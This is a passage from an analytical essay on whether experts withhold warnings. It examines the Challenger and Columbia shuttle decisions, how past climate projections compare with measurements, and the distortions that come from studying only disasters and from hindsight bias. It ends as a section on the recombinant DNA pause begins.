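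On a first call, at 5.45 in the evening, Judson Lovingood, a manager at Marshall, thought Thiokol was recommending a delay, while his superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed looking into. Lovingood suggested telling Arnold Aldrich, who ran the whole shuttle programme from Houston, but Reinartz decided not to.

The main call began at 8.45 and linked 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Boisjoly explained how cold would slow the first ring. One of his charts came unchanged from the August briefing, where it had helped to explain why NASA could keep flying. When somebody asked him to put a number on his concern, he said he couldn't, but he knew the cold was "away from goodness". He had been trying for months to get better measurements of how fast cold rubber springs back, but Thiokol had only just scheduled the tests. Because of the delays his team had complained about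 in October, he didn't have the evidence NASA now wanted.

Lund then gave Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F, their lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was in the twenties.

George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by this, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters, argued that if the first ring was slow to seal, the second would seal the joint. He objected to Thiokol inventing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, and asked whether it expected him to wait until April. He later said people had taken the remark out of context, and he doubted that anyone in Utah had heard it. Someone pointed out that gas had got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for the boosters, said he could not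 recommend launching against his engineers' advice. He then asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues in Utah.

They took about thirty minutes. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, said they had to make a management decision. Thompson left his seat, put a pad of paper in front of the managers and sketched the joint for them again. When he saw he wasn't getting through, he stopped. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot from the cold flight and the warm one, then stopped too. In a later account on the Online Ethics Center site, he recalled "cold stares" and a feeling of helplessness. About ten engineers were present. None spoke in favour of launching, by Boisjoly's account, but none of the others kept arguing against it. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the four managers agreed to recommend a launch.

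At about eleven o'clock Kilminster read the new recommendation over the phone. Reinartz testified to the Rogers Commission that he asked everyone whether they disagreed and that nobody answered. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, was sitting across from Reinartz.

During the break, McDonald had argued to Mulloy and Reinartz that NASA shouldn't fly below 40°F, the lowest temperature for which he understood the motor to be qualified, and said he wouldn't want to explain such a decision to a board of inquiry. After the call, he raised the seals again, along with ice on the launch pad and rough seas where ships were waiting to recover the boosters. But his only comment to the whole group, just before the break, was that Kilminster should consider Hardy's point about the second ring. He later said he had meant to show the danger to the first ring, but most listeners, including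 Thiokol's managers, thought he was supporting the launch.

### Why the objections stopped

Boisjoly told the commission that he had done all he could. He believed that managers had a right to hear an engineer's advice and decide against it, so he saw no point in arguing further once they had decided. He deferred to rank, but only after telling his superiors exactly what he thought. Embarrassment does not seem to have held him back, and his fellow engineers had broadly agreed with him all afternoon.

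The managers' change of mind is harder to explain. Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that its motor was ready to fly. That night he and his colleagues were trying to prove that it would fail, and they couldn't. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission, told Boisjoly that such a proof was impossible, because five of the seals held the next morning. People who have to prove that a machine is unsafe will usually lose the argument if they can honestly say only that it might be.

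This explanation is more favorable to Lund than the idea that he gave in to a customer, but accounts from people with no reason to protect him support it. Boisjoly and McDonald, who opposed the decision, both described the same reversal. William Riehl, a materials engineer listening at Marshall, wrote a note to himself asking whether anyone had ever expected to see Marshall want to fly when Thiokol didn't.

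The commission concluded that Thiokol had changed its position at Marshall's urging, "to accommodate a major customer". The Public's Radio, in *40 years after Challenger*, reports that Thiokol's contract was worth $800 million, was due for renewal that year, and carried a $10 million penalty for any launch delay that the boosters caused. A month earlier, NASA had announced that it would invite other companies to compete for the work. But Marshall's managers denied applying pressure, and Mason said their remarks had made little difference to him. The contract would also have penalised Thiokol for a failed launch. A manager who expected the joint to fail would therefore have had good commercial reason to wait for a warmer day, so Thiokol's managers had probably persuaded themselves that it would hold.

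### The Marshall engineers who agreed

At least two engineers at Marshall thought Thiokol's first recommendation was right, but neither spoke on the call. Ben Powers, who worked on the motor, told both his boss, John McCarty, and the boosters' chief engineer that he supported the contractor "100 percent" and that it was too cold to launch. Keith Coates, a former chief engineer for the motor, had brought up the cold with project officials before the call.

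Dunar and Waring take their reasons from interviews with the commission's staff. Powers said that he had told his boss and left the next step to him, because "you don't override your chain of command". McCarty passed nothing on to Hardy and said that Powers could have spoken for himself. Coates said he had not gone to great lengths to stop the launch because he had no formal responsibility for the motor. Another Marshall manager, Lawrence Wear, insisted that people there were free to say anything, but admitted that "when the boss had spoken, they might quiet down".

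Powers is among the clearest examples in these cases of an expert who withheld a warning. He was on the call and believed the launch was dangerous. He explained his silence after the accident, but McCarty's reply confirms that Powers had told him. On the morning of the launch, Powers told a colleague that the crew had no better than a fifty-fifty chance.

He might also have made a difference. Hardy had asked his advisers not to let him "make a dumb mistake", but he did not poll all his engineers, and he testified that none of his key advisers had disagreed with him. Thiokol's managers could tell themselves that only their own engineers were worried, whereas an objection from inside NASA would have given them a second opinion from outside the company.

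The people who made the final decision to launch did not know about the argument. Late that night Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich to discuss the recovery ships, but they did not mention the O-rings. At five in the morning they told Marshall's director, William Lucas, who had no formal part in the launch decision. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the commission, compared this to reporting a fire to the mayor instead of the fire department. Mulloy testified that he had not told Aldrich because the question belonged at his own level of management, which had resolved it. Marshall's representative in Florida thought rivalry with the Houston centre was part of the reason. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit. He was speaking with hindsight, but NASA routinely stopped launches for smaller reasons. After the hearings,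 Lucas still did not consider the process flawed, the Los Angeles Times reported in *NASA Officials Defend Methods, Score Engineers*.

### Rockwell's softened warning

Rockwell, which built the shuttle itself, also had doubts that morning. It worried that ice from the launch tower would damage the heat-resistant tiles. Rocco Petrone, the head of its shuttle division, watched the pad on television from California and told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it was not safe to launch.

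His message became weaker on its way to NASA. One of those managers, Robert Glaysher, recalled first saying that Rockwell could not be 100 per cent sure it was safe, then correcting himself to say that Rockwell could not assure NASA it was safe. Aldrich remembered hearing that Rockwell would not give "an unqualified go" because of a small additional risk. A Rockwell vice president who discussed the ice with NASA by telephone said he had never used the words "no-go". NASA's director of shuttle engineering had heard Rockwell object to launches before, and this did not sound like an objection.

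The Rogers Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous and also criticised NASA for going ahead. The ice played no part in the accident, but the episode shows how a warning can weaken without anyone deciding to suppress it. Each man described the uncertainty accurately but left out the conclusion Petrone had drawn from it.

### How the damage became normal

Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) explains why experienced managers were so hard to persuade. She found that they had mostly followed the rules, although she had expected to find people breaking them under pressure. She called what had happened the normalization of deviance.

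In Vaughan's account, engineers repeatedly found damage that the design did not allow for and formally acknowledged that the risk had grown. They studied the damage, found a reason to think the risk tolerable, and accepted it. Each time the shuttle returned safely, the next, slightly worse damage became easier to accept. She thought two features of NASA encouraged this. Staff had come to see tight schedules and budgets as an ordinary part of engineering. Reports also became shorter and more confident as they moved up the hierarchy, so senior managers saw the conclusions without the doubts.

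The O-ring records fit this description well. After the April 1985 flight, Marshall imposed a formal ban on launches until engineers had resolved the problem, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. The engineers had blamed the damage on a leak test whose pressure was too low to reveal a faulty ring, so they raised it. By the end of the year Mulloy was telling headquarters that flights with eroded rings had "no anomalies", because he now expected erosion. On 23 January 1986, five days before the accident, a Marshall report listed the problem as closed because Thiokol had a plan to fix it.

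In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman attacked the reasoning behind these decisions. On one flight, gas had burned a third of the way through a ring's radius. Tests suggested that a ring would fail only if the damage were three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The bridge has no safety factor, because its beams were not supposed to crack. Thiokol also had a computer model that predicted the erosion, but Feynman found that it relied on a curve fitted to scattered data, with some points at twice the predicted value.

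Normalization is different from silence. Dunar and Waring argue that Marshall told its superiors so little because it was confident, not because it was covering up. But normalization makes it harder for people who still have doubts to speak up. Boisjoly and his colleagues had helped justify earlier flights, so on 27 January they had to argue against reasoning they had contributed to.

### One in a hundred or one in 100,000

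Feynman also asked people at NASA to estimate the chance that a flight would end in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. The answers ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from management. He noted that at odds of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

But a safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for a mature design, and that great care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100. Each shuttle used two such rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA replied that those figures were for unmanned rockets, and that on a manned flight the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether this meant the chance was close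 to 1 or ought to be.

The engineers did not all agree, as their estimates for the shuttle's three liquid-fuel main engines show.

| Source of the estimate | Chance that the main engines cause a failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

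In factors of ten, the risk estimate from Rocketdyne's engineers was closer to management's than to that of the engineers at Marshall. Rocketdyne's engineers knew the engines best, but they also worked for the company that sold them. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68. Two losses are too few to estimate the risk precisely, but they make management's figure of 1 in 100,000 almost impossible to believe.

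An engineer who put the risk at 1 in 100 was not necessarily withholding a warning, because some people will accept those odds for a flight into space. The engineers gave Feynman their figures when he asked, but their own managers apparently had not asked, or had not believed the answer. One of the seven people on Challenger was a schoolteacher, who had more reason than a professional astronaut to want to know which estimate was right.

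### Whether a better chart would have stopped the launch

Edward Tufte, a specialist in presenting data, put some of the blame on the engineers. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), he argued that they had reached the right conclusion but hidden the evidence for it in more than a dozen cluttered charts, none of which plotted damage against temperature for every flight. He believed nobody would have dared to launch after seeing such a chart.

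The figures in Dunar and Waring show what such a plot would have revealed. Of the 24 earlier flights, 20 took place at 66°F or warmer, and three of those 20 had problems with the O-rings in the joints between segments. All four colder flights had O-ring problems. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four coldest flights being among the seven with problems would have been (7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (24 × 23 × 22 × 21), or about 1 in 300.

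The discussion that night focused on two flights, one at 53°F and one at 75°F. Seals had leaked on both, so temperature seemed not to matter. The discussion left out the 17 flights without seal damage, which provided nearly all the evidence that seals usually worked in warm weather.

Boisjoly answered Tufte in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002), written with Wade Robison and two other colleagues. They said the engineers could not have drawn the chart that evening because they did not have the O-ring temperatures for every flight. They also said Tufte had confused air temperature with O-ring temperature and combined different kinds of damage into a single score. The engineers were worried about gas blowing past the rings, and they had a physical explanation of why cold would make this worse.

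This is a good defence of what Boisjoly did with a few hours' notice, but a weaker one of Thiokol and Marshall, which had had a year since the first cold flight to collect and compare the temperatures. The chart might not have settled the argument either. Four motors test-fired on the ground at about 50°F had not leaked, though workers had packed their putty differently. Mulloy could also have replied that no damage had yet caused an accident. A plot of flights between 53°F and the low eighties could not show what would happen in the twenties. The engineers needed the physical argument they made to show that, supported by the measurements they had spent months trying to get. McDonald told the Rogers Commission that the evidence was not totally conclusive but pointed in the wrong direction, which ought to be enough to postpone a launch by a day.

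### Columbia, 2003

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the front edge of the left wing. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat the damage as something to repair after landing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, recognised this as the process Vaughan had described.

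Film of the launch showed the foam hitting the wing but not whether it had caused damage. Rodney Rocha, a structural engineer at the Johnson Space Center in Houston, helped lead the team assessing the damage. On 19 January he e-mailed to ask whether the astronauts had instructions to inspect the wing, but got no answer. Two days later he asked a manager whether NASA could "beg" other agencies for help, meaning the military, which had equipment that could photograph the shuttle in orbit. Other staff made similar requests, and the Defense Department had begun to look into it when Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, stopped the request. She had looked for anyone with a formal requirement for the pictures and found nobody, but she had not asked Rocha's team.

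Rocha then wrote an e-mail in which he called the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He warned of potentially grave hazards and cited the posters around NASA that told staff to speak up if something wasn't safe. He printed the e-mail and showed it to a colleague, but he never sent it. On 24 January another engineer told Ham's team that the analysis had found no threat to the flight. Rocha was at the meeting and said nothing. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and the shuttle broke up over Texas, killing its crew of seven.

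Rocha told the investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. He had already raised the matter with his superior, and he deferred to management's decision. In a television interview he said that he had felt too far below Ham in the organisation to challenge her. He gave these explanations after the accident, but he wrote the unsent e-mail before it, so the e-mail shows what he believed at the time and that he decided against saying it in those words. Few cases offer such direct evidence of an expert writing a warning and then withholding it.

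He wanted pictures because he did not know how bad the damage was, and the e-mail does not show that he expected Columbia to be lost. By 24 January his team's analysis may also have partly reassured him, although it relied on a computer program that engineers had tested only on much smaller pieces of debris. Pictures might not have saved the crew. The board thought NASA could perhaps have sent up another shuttle, Atlantis, to rescue them, but only if it had discovered the damage within the first few days and then taken considerable risks.

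Boisjoly's case and Rocha's are therefore different failures. Boisjoly put his full argument to the managers who were about to decide, and they overruled him. Rocha asked for pictures that might show whether there was a danger, and when he was refused, he kept his strongest words from the people who could have reversed the decision. He was in one respect worse placed than Boisjoly, because managers wanted evidence of serious damage before they would request the pictures that might have provided it. Rocha is more like Powers, who told his boss about his concerns but stayed silent during the 1986 call.

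### What NASA changed

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the joint, adding a third O-ring and heaters, and set up a new safety office at its headquarters. The Columbia board found that this had not been enough. Safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding, and managers who said anyone could bring them concerns did little to find out who disagreed. Engineers again had to prove that a flight was unsafe. The board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

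The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority, with its own funding, to control the shuttle's engineering requirements and any waivers of them. Under that arrangement, Mulloy could not have lifted the launch ban on his own programme six times. NASA also created an engineering and safety centre outside the shuttle programme, where any employee could raise a technical concern, and later added a formal dissent procedure to its rules. Crews on the remaining shuttle flights routinely inspected the heat shield in orbit, so engineers in Rocha's position no longer had to ask for pictures.

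A formal way to bypass their superiors would have helped Powers and Rocha most, since both said they went no further because of the chain of command. But such a route works only if an engineer is willing to use it and has time. Boisjoly had about twelve hours, mostly at night, between the end of the teleconference and the launch, and he would have had to tell strangers in Houston that his own company's signed recommendation was wrong.

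## Climate scientists: have projections been understated?

Investigators of the shuttle accidents had to reconstruct what a few dozen engineers believed and said. Climate science allows a broader test, because researchers have published numerical projections of warming since 1970 and anyone can check them against later measurements. If climate scientists habitually understate danger, most of their projections should have turned out too low. This test includes scientists who never protested in writing, and it doesn't rely on anyone's account of their own motives. But it can't show why a projection was low, since a scientist could reach the same number through an honest mistake or through timidity.

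Many of the projections come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that assesses the research every few years. Its reports represent a consensus among thousands of scientists and most of the world's governments.

### Hansen and the ice sheets

When car manufacturers sued California's air regulator, James Hansen of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies said under questioning that sea level would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. The manufacturers' lawyer challenged him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed, and he couldn't. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, Hansen (2007) recalls that this dismayed him because the relevant scientists had seemed deeply worried about the ice sheets in conversations and e-mails.

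Hansen blamed scientific reticence, which he thought was partly a by-product of the scepticism that makes science work. Journals accept a paper more readily if it has many caveats and doesn't claim too much. He also suspected a "John Mercer effect". In 1978 Mercer had suggested that burning fossil fuels could make the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrate and raise the sea by several metres. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called this alarmist as more authoritative, and he believed cautious scientists did better at winning research money. After he published a paper on the likely effects of fossil fuels in 1981, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and criticised the paper.

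Hansen's best evidence that his colleagues believed more than they said is about warming rather than sea level. In 1988 he told Congress that human-caused warming was under way. The next year, the journalist Richard Kerr reported from a conference in Amherst, Massachusetts. Participants told him that most of them would say in a secret ballot that greenhouse warming was "probably there". It bothered them that a scientist was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves".

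Kerr recorded this at the time, so it is better evidence than a memoir. It doesn't fit the idea that experts stay silent until someone else speaks first, because Hansen had already spoken. The participants may have feared the reception he got, or they may have thought that "probably" was too weak a basis for testimony to Congress. Hansen's only evidence about the ice sheets was his impression of private conversations, and he conceded that he could not see how to prove that his colleagues were holding back.

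Hansen's own forecast is also hard to check so far, because most of the rise comes late. He supposed that melting ice sheets would add 1 centimetre to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and that this amount would double every decade. That comes to only 3 centimetres by 2025 but about 5 metres by 2095, half of it in the last ten years. Hansen admitted that he couldn't prove the doubling time, but argued that it was far more realistic than a steady rise because melting speeds itself up. Wet ice absorbs more sunlight, and meltwater runs down through the ice and helps it slide towards the sea.

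### The "least drama" hypothesis

Six years later, in *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) looked for the same bias across the field. They proposed that scientists err "on the side of least drama" by demanding more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one.

They collected earlier comparisons of IPCC projections with what had happened. Temperature had risen about as expected. Sea level, heavy rain in wet regions and the loss of Arctic summer ice had all outpaced the projections, and carbon dioxide emissions were following the highest scenarios. The IPCC had also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. The IPCC's wording on hurricanes was slightly stronger than a later expert group's. The first IPCC report, in 1990, had overestimated both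 warming and sea-level rise.

These comparisons were not fully independent of one another. Several used much the same measurements, and Hansen co-wrote the 2007 paper that the review began with. Most covered less than twenty years, which is short for a climate trend.

Brysse and colleagues attributed the pattern mainly to the scientific norms of restraint, objectivity, scepticism and distrust of emotion. Conventional statistics has a similar bias, since it sets a stricter limit on the risk of reporting a false effect than on the risk of missing a real one. To separate the norms from politics, Brysse and colleagues looked at a dispute with no industry or policy at stake. In the 1980s many geologists resisted the theory that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too sensational. This suggests that scientists can distrust dramatic claims even when nobody is threatening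 them, although geologists also had a history of rejecting catastrophic explanations such as biblical floods.

Accusations of alarmism also push scientists toward understatement. In January 1992 NASA scientists found high levels of ozone-destroying chlorine over the Arctic, and in February they warned that an ozone hole could open that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and a scientist at another federal agency implied that this was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases "until we have a complete story to tell". The Arctic did lose enough ozone for a hole in the winter of 2010–11, when the stratosphere stayed cold long enough.

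Two ozone scientists told Brysse that the IPCC's reports were milder than they might have been. Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, said that for many scenarios scientists' best guesses were worse than the published ones. Neil Harris, who had contributed to two of the reports, thought that each had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. He thought this was partly due to the attacks on Ben Santer, lead author of the 1995 report's chapter attributing global warming to human activity.

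Even so, Brysse and colleagues did not think such attacks could explain the whole pattern. The fiercest attacks were in the United States, but IPCC authors come from all over the world, and the underestimates began before some of the best-known attacks.

### Temperature and emissions

The most thorough check of past temperature projections found no bias in either direction. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with measurements up to 2017, or to the end of the projection if that came sooner. Ten matched the measurements within the margin of error, four predicted too much warming and three too little.

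A projection can fail because the model misrepresents the climate or because people emit more or less than its authors assumed. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues divided each projection's warming (ΔT) by its forcing (ΔF), which is the extra heating in watts per square metre from greenhouse gases and other human causes. They then multiplied the result by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

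implied warming for doubled carbon dioxide = 3.7 × ΔT ÷ ΔF

By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with the measurements. Hansen, who complained of his colleagues' reticence, had forecast too much warming in his 1988 paper. His middle scenario, which he thought the most plausible, overestimated the warming by about 54 per cent, mostly because he expected more methane and halocarbons (a group of industrial gases) than there turned out to be. Forcing grew 27 per cent faster in the scenario than it did in reality. Correcting for this leaves the projection about 21 per cent too high (1.54 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 1.21), which is within the margin of error.

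The economist Ross McKitrick, a critic of climate models, also separates climate from emissions, pointing out that the emission forecasts come from social and economic projections outside the climate model (McKitrick 2020). Correcting for errors in those forecasts is a fair way to test the model's physics, but the public heard the uncorrected forecast.

The climatologist Roy Spencer argues that scientists exaggerate. In *Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025*, he writes that much alarm comes from publications that favour the models with the most warming and combine them with excessive emissions scenarios. He has a point about emissions, since most of the older projections that Hausfather and colleagues examined overestimated future carbon dioxide, some by as much as 40 parts per million. The 2013 review treated emissions near the top of the range as a sign of understatement,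 but that finding described the decade before the 2008 financial crisis.

The usual reply is that modellers can't predict economic growth or policy, so they run a range of scenarios and deliberately make the top one extreme. Hansen's 1988 paper warned that emissions in its highest scenario "must eventually be on the high side of reality". This is a good defence of the modellers, but it doesn't cover a study of future floods or crop failures that uses only the highest scenario and presents it as what to expect. Such a study could give readers an exaggerated warning even if its model slightly underestimates how fast ice melts.

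Recent data have not settled whether climate models project too much warming or too little. Human activity had warmed the planet by 1.37°C in 2025, according to Earth System Science Data's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026). In RealClimate's *2025 Updates* (2026), the climate scientists who run the blog added the year's data to their comparisons and found results similar to the previous year's. In Skeptical Science's updated *Comparing climate models with observations*, Hausfather finds that older models fit the warming since 1970 better, while the newest fit the last two decades better. He thinks it is too early to say whether the world is warming faster than the older models projected.

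A newer claim would directly support the "least drama" hypothesis. *The world is on track to warm 25% more* (Aris, 2026) reports on a new method of grading climate models. Under this method, the accurate models are the ones scientists had set aside for predicting too much warming, and existing policies would lead to 3.25°C of warming instead of 2.6°C. If other researchers confirm this, scientists will have wrongly discarded the more alarming results. But the finding so far rests on one new method, and the record of past temperature projections shows no tendency to understate warming.

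### Sea level

The case for understatement is stronger for sea level.

| IPCC report | Projected rise | Measured rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Almost 8 cm over 30 years | 9 cm |
| 2001 | Less than 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year (1993–2006) |
| 2007 | 18–59 cm by 2100, leaving out faster ice flow | Too early to say |

Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* describes the study behind the first row, by Torbjörn Törnqvist, Sönke Dangendorf and colleagues. Törnqvist was amazed at how well such crude models had done. But the projection was accurate partly because its errors offset each other. It underestimated the contribution from ice sheets, the one Hansen worried about, by more than 2 centimetres and the total by only a little over 1, so it must have overestimated the other contributions by roughly 1 centimetre.

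The first two rows concern different reports and partly different periods, so they do not contradict each other, even though scientists were nearly right in the 1990s according to one and badly wrong a few years later according to the other. A projection in which the rise speeds up will look worse when checked over its early years than over a full thirty. Both errors are still in the direction we would expect from the 2013 review.

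Later projections have been more accurate. Camargo's *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* found that regional projections agreed with measurements, within the 90 per cent confidence interval, over 96 per cent of the ocean's area. The measured rise from added water, mainly melted ice, tended to be lower than projected. If scientists were still playing down the ice sheets' contribution, it should have been higher than projected.

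### Arctic sea ice

Arctic sea ice shows how much the answer can depend on when projections are compared with observations. In September 2007 the summer ice shrank to a record low, below the worst case in the models the IPCC had used. It reached another record low in 2012, shortly before the "least drama" paper appeared, and the models looked far too optimistic.

The loss then slowed. *Why the recent slowdown in Arctic sea ice loss is only temporary* (England, 2025) reports that the ice left at the end of summer has halved since the late 1970s but has shown no statistically significant decline for about 20 years. *Minimal Arctic sea ice loss in the last 20 years* (England, Polvani and colleagues, 2025) found that climate models produce such pauses fairly often through natural variation alone, and that this one could plausibly last another five to ten years. Natural variation probably also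 exaggerated the earlier rapid loss, so the 2007 record low was weaker evidence of overly cautious forecasting than it seemed.

The pause does not mean the danger has passed. Winter ice was low in both 2025 and 2026, and one of the same researchers takes this as a clear sign that the loss has not stopped (University of Southampton's *Arctic winter sea ice returns to significant decline* (2026)).

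### Why a projection comes out low

A sea-level projection can be too low because scientists don't know about a process that raises sea level, because they know about it but their procedure leaves it out, or because they are afraid to publish what they think.

The 1996 report is mostly an example of ignorance. Scientists then knew little about how warm ocean water could destabilise the Antarctic ice from below, so they had no warning to withhold. Gaps in knowledge can also produce errors that all point the same way. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that if the climate responds faster and faster as it warms, forecasts may always lag behind it, regardless of the forecasters' temperament.

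Procedure better explains the sea-level range in the 2007 report. Satellites had shown parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than the models predicted. The authors could have used the faulty models with a caveat, made rough estimates by simpler methods, or labelled their range a probable minimum. Instead, they added up what they could calculate and assumed the ice sheets would keep flowing at roughly the same rate. Richard Alley, a lead author, said "we dug our heels in" because they didn't know enough to give an answer. Individual scientists soon published estimates of sea-level rise as high as two metres.

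The report stated openly what it had left out. But newspapers reported that the IPCC had reduced its forecast, as Hansen complained, because readers remember a projected range better than the footnote that qualifies it. The authors told interviewers that they had made the best judgment they could with the available evidence. New findings supported their caution almost immediately, including one that a Greenland glacier had sped up and then slowed down again. Hansen thought one glacier proved little, just as one cold snap proves little about global warming.

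Fear is the explanation with the weakest evidence. Shanklin and Harris spoke years after the events and partly about other people's opinions. NASA's silence after the ozone episode is better documented, but the agency had just issued a warning that didn't come true, so some extra caution was reasonable.

Gavin Schmidt, a climate modeller at Hansen's old institute and a co-author of the study of 17 temperature projections, doubts that the pattern exists. In *The best case for worst case scenarios* (2019), he argues that the supposed examples show a preference for what scientists can quantify, not a dislike of drama. Plenty of scientists make dramatic predictions, he writes, such as two researchers who extended a curve to forecast the loss of Arctic sea ice in the 2010s. He criticised that forecast because it had no physical basis. He also finds little evidence that scientists play down the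 worst cases to keep the public hopeful.

A climate scientist who signed himself "stefan" replied in the comments that such forecasters are exceptions. He wrote that scientists who speak out risk ridicule from colleagues, public attacks and a loss of credibility, while groups writing by consensus favour whatever most people can accept. He and Gavin Schmidt could both be right about 2007. Under a rule that favours what they can calculate, scientists will leave out the least understood dangers even if none of them is afraid, and a nervous author can also use the rule as a respectable reason to leave them out.

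To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need three figures from the same scientists at the same time: an anonymous estimate, the estimate in their own papers, and the one in the report they signed. If all three were equally low, the scientists didn't know. If their papers gave higher figures than the report, the report's procedure probably lowered its estimate. If only the anonymous estimates were high, the scientists were holding something back, perhaps out of fear or because they won't publish a hunch.

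Scientists who merely dislike publishing hunches should withhold both reassuring and alarming ones. Fear of seeming alarmist would suppress only the alarming ones, and the gap between the two should widen after a public attack like the one on Santer. Neither Hansen nor Brysse and colleagues had figures on how often scientists withheld each kind. Kerr's report of how people would have voted in Amherst comes closest, but that vote never took place.

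## Warnings that proved wrong, and the bias of looking only at disasters

People searched the files on the Tacoma bridge, the DC-10, Teton Dam and the two shuttles because all of these had failed. Studying only cases that ended badly, which is called selection on the outcome, makes experts' doubts look much more reliable than they are.

### Counting only the failures

Suppose engineers built 1,000 large projects and 20 failed. An expert had serious doubts beforehand about 80 per cent of the failures and 20 per cent of the rest.

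| | Expert had doubts | Expert had none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Did not fail | 196 | 784 | 980 |
| Total | 212 | 788 | 1,000 |

A historian of disasters sees only the first row, the failures, and finds that the expert foresaw 16 of the 20. A manager has to respond to doubts before anyone knows how a project will end, so the first column, which counts all the expert's doubts, matters more to him. Of those 212 doubts, 196 (92 per cent) were not followed by a failure.

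Managers still have good reason to listen to an expert's doubts, even though most come to nothing. A project that worried the expert had a 7.5 per cent chance of failing (16 in 212), about 15 times the 0.5 per cent chance for one that didn't (4 in 788).

These figures are invented. To get real ones, researchers would have to record engineers' doubts at the start of many projects and then follow all the projects, including the uneventful ones.

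### Hindsight bias

Even a historian with a fair sample of cases would have trouble judging what people could have known. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this problem in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). He gave Israeli students a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the British war against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and four ways it might have ended. One group learned nothing about the outcome. Four other groups each read an extra sentence presenting a different ending as true, so most of them were misinformed. All the students then used the account to estimate how likely each ending had been.

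Students who had read that the British won gave a British victory a 57 per cent chance on average, compared with 34 per cent among students who didn't know the outcome. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events, and in every one the reported ending seemed more likely to the students who had read it. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, and the proportional increase was largest for unlikely endings. The reported ending also affected which facts students thought mattered. Those who believed the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after some sharp defeats. An investigator reading old memos after a crash may likewise find the one that predicted it more striking than its first readers did.

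In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In a third, 94 students tried to guess the answers of students who didn't know the outcome, and overestimated by 8.7 points. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failures. Psychologists have found the bias in many other settings, so the failures cast more doubt on Fischhoff's tasks than on the bias itself.

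Hindsight bias can also harm experts who didn't warn. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and a former official to six years in prison for manslaughter, after an earthquake killed about 300 people in L'Aquila. *Looking Backward and Forward* (Bernstein et al., 2016) attributes the verdict to hindsight bias. But prosecutors had also accused the seven of reassuring residents too confidently, and a court can judge that charge without assuming that anyone could have predicted the earthquake. An appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014 and reduced the official's sentence to two years.

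### The recombinant DNA pause

Some experts have raised an alarm before they had much evidence. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to bacterial DNA. Berg planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but other scientists persuaded him not to because the altered bacteria might escape from the laboratory.

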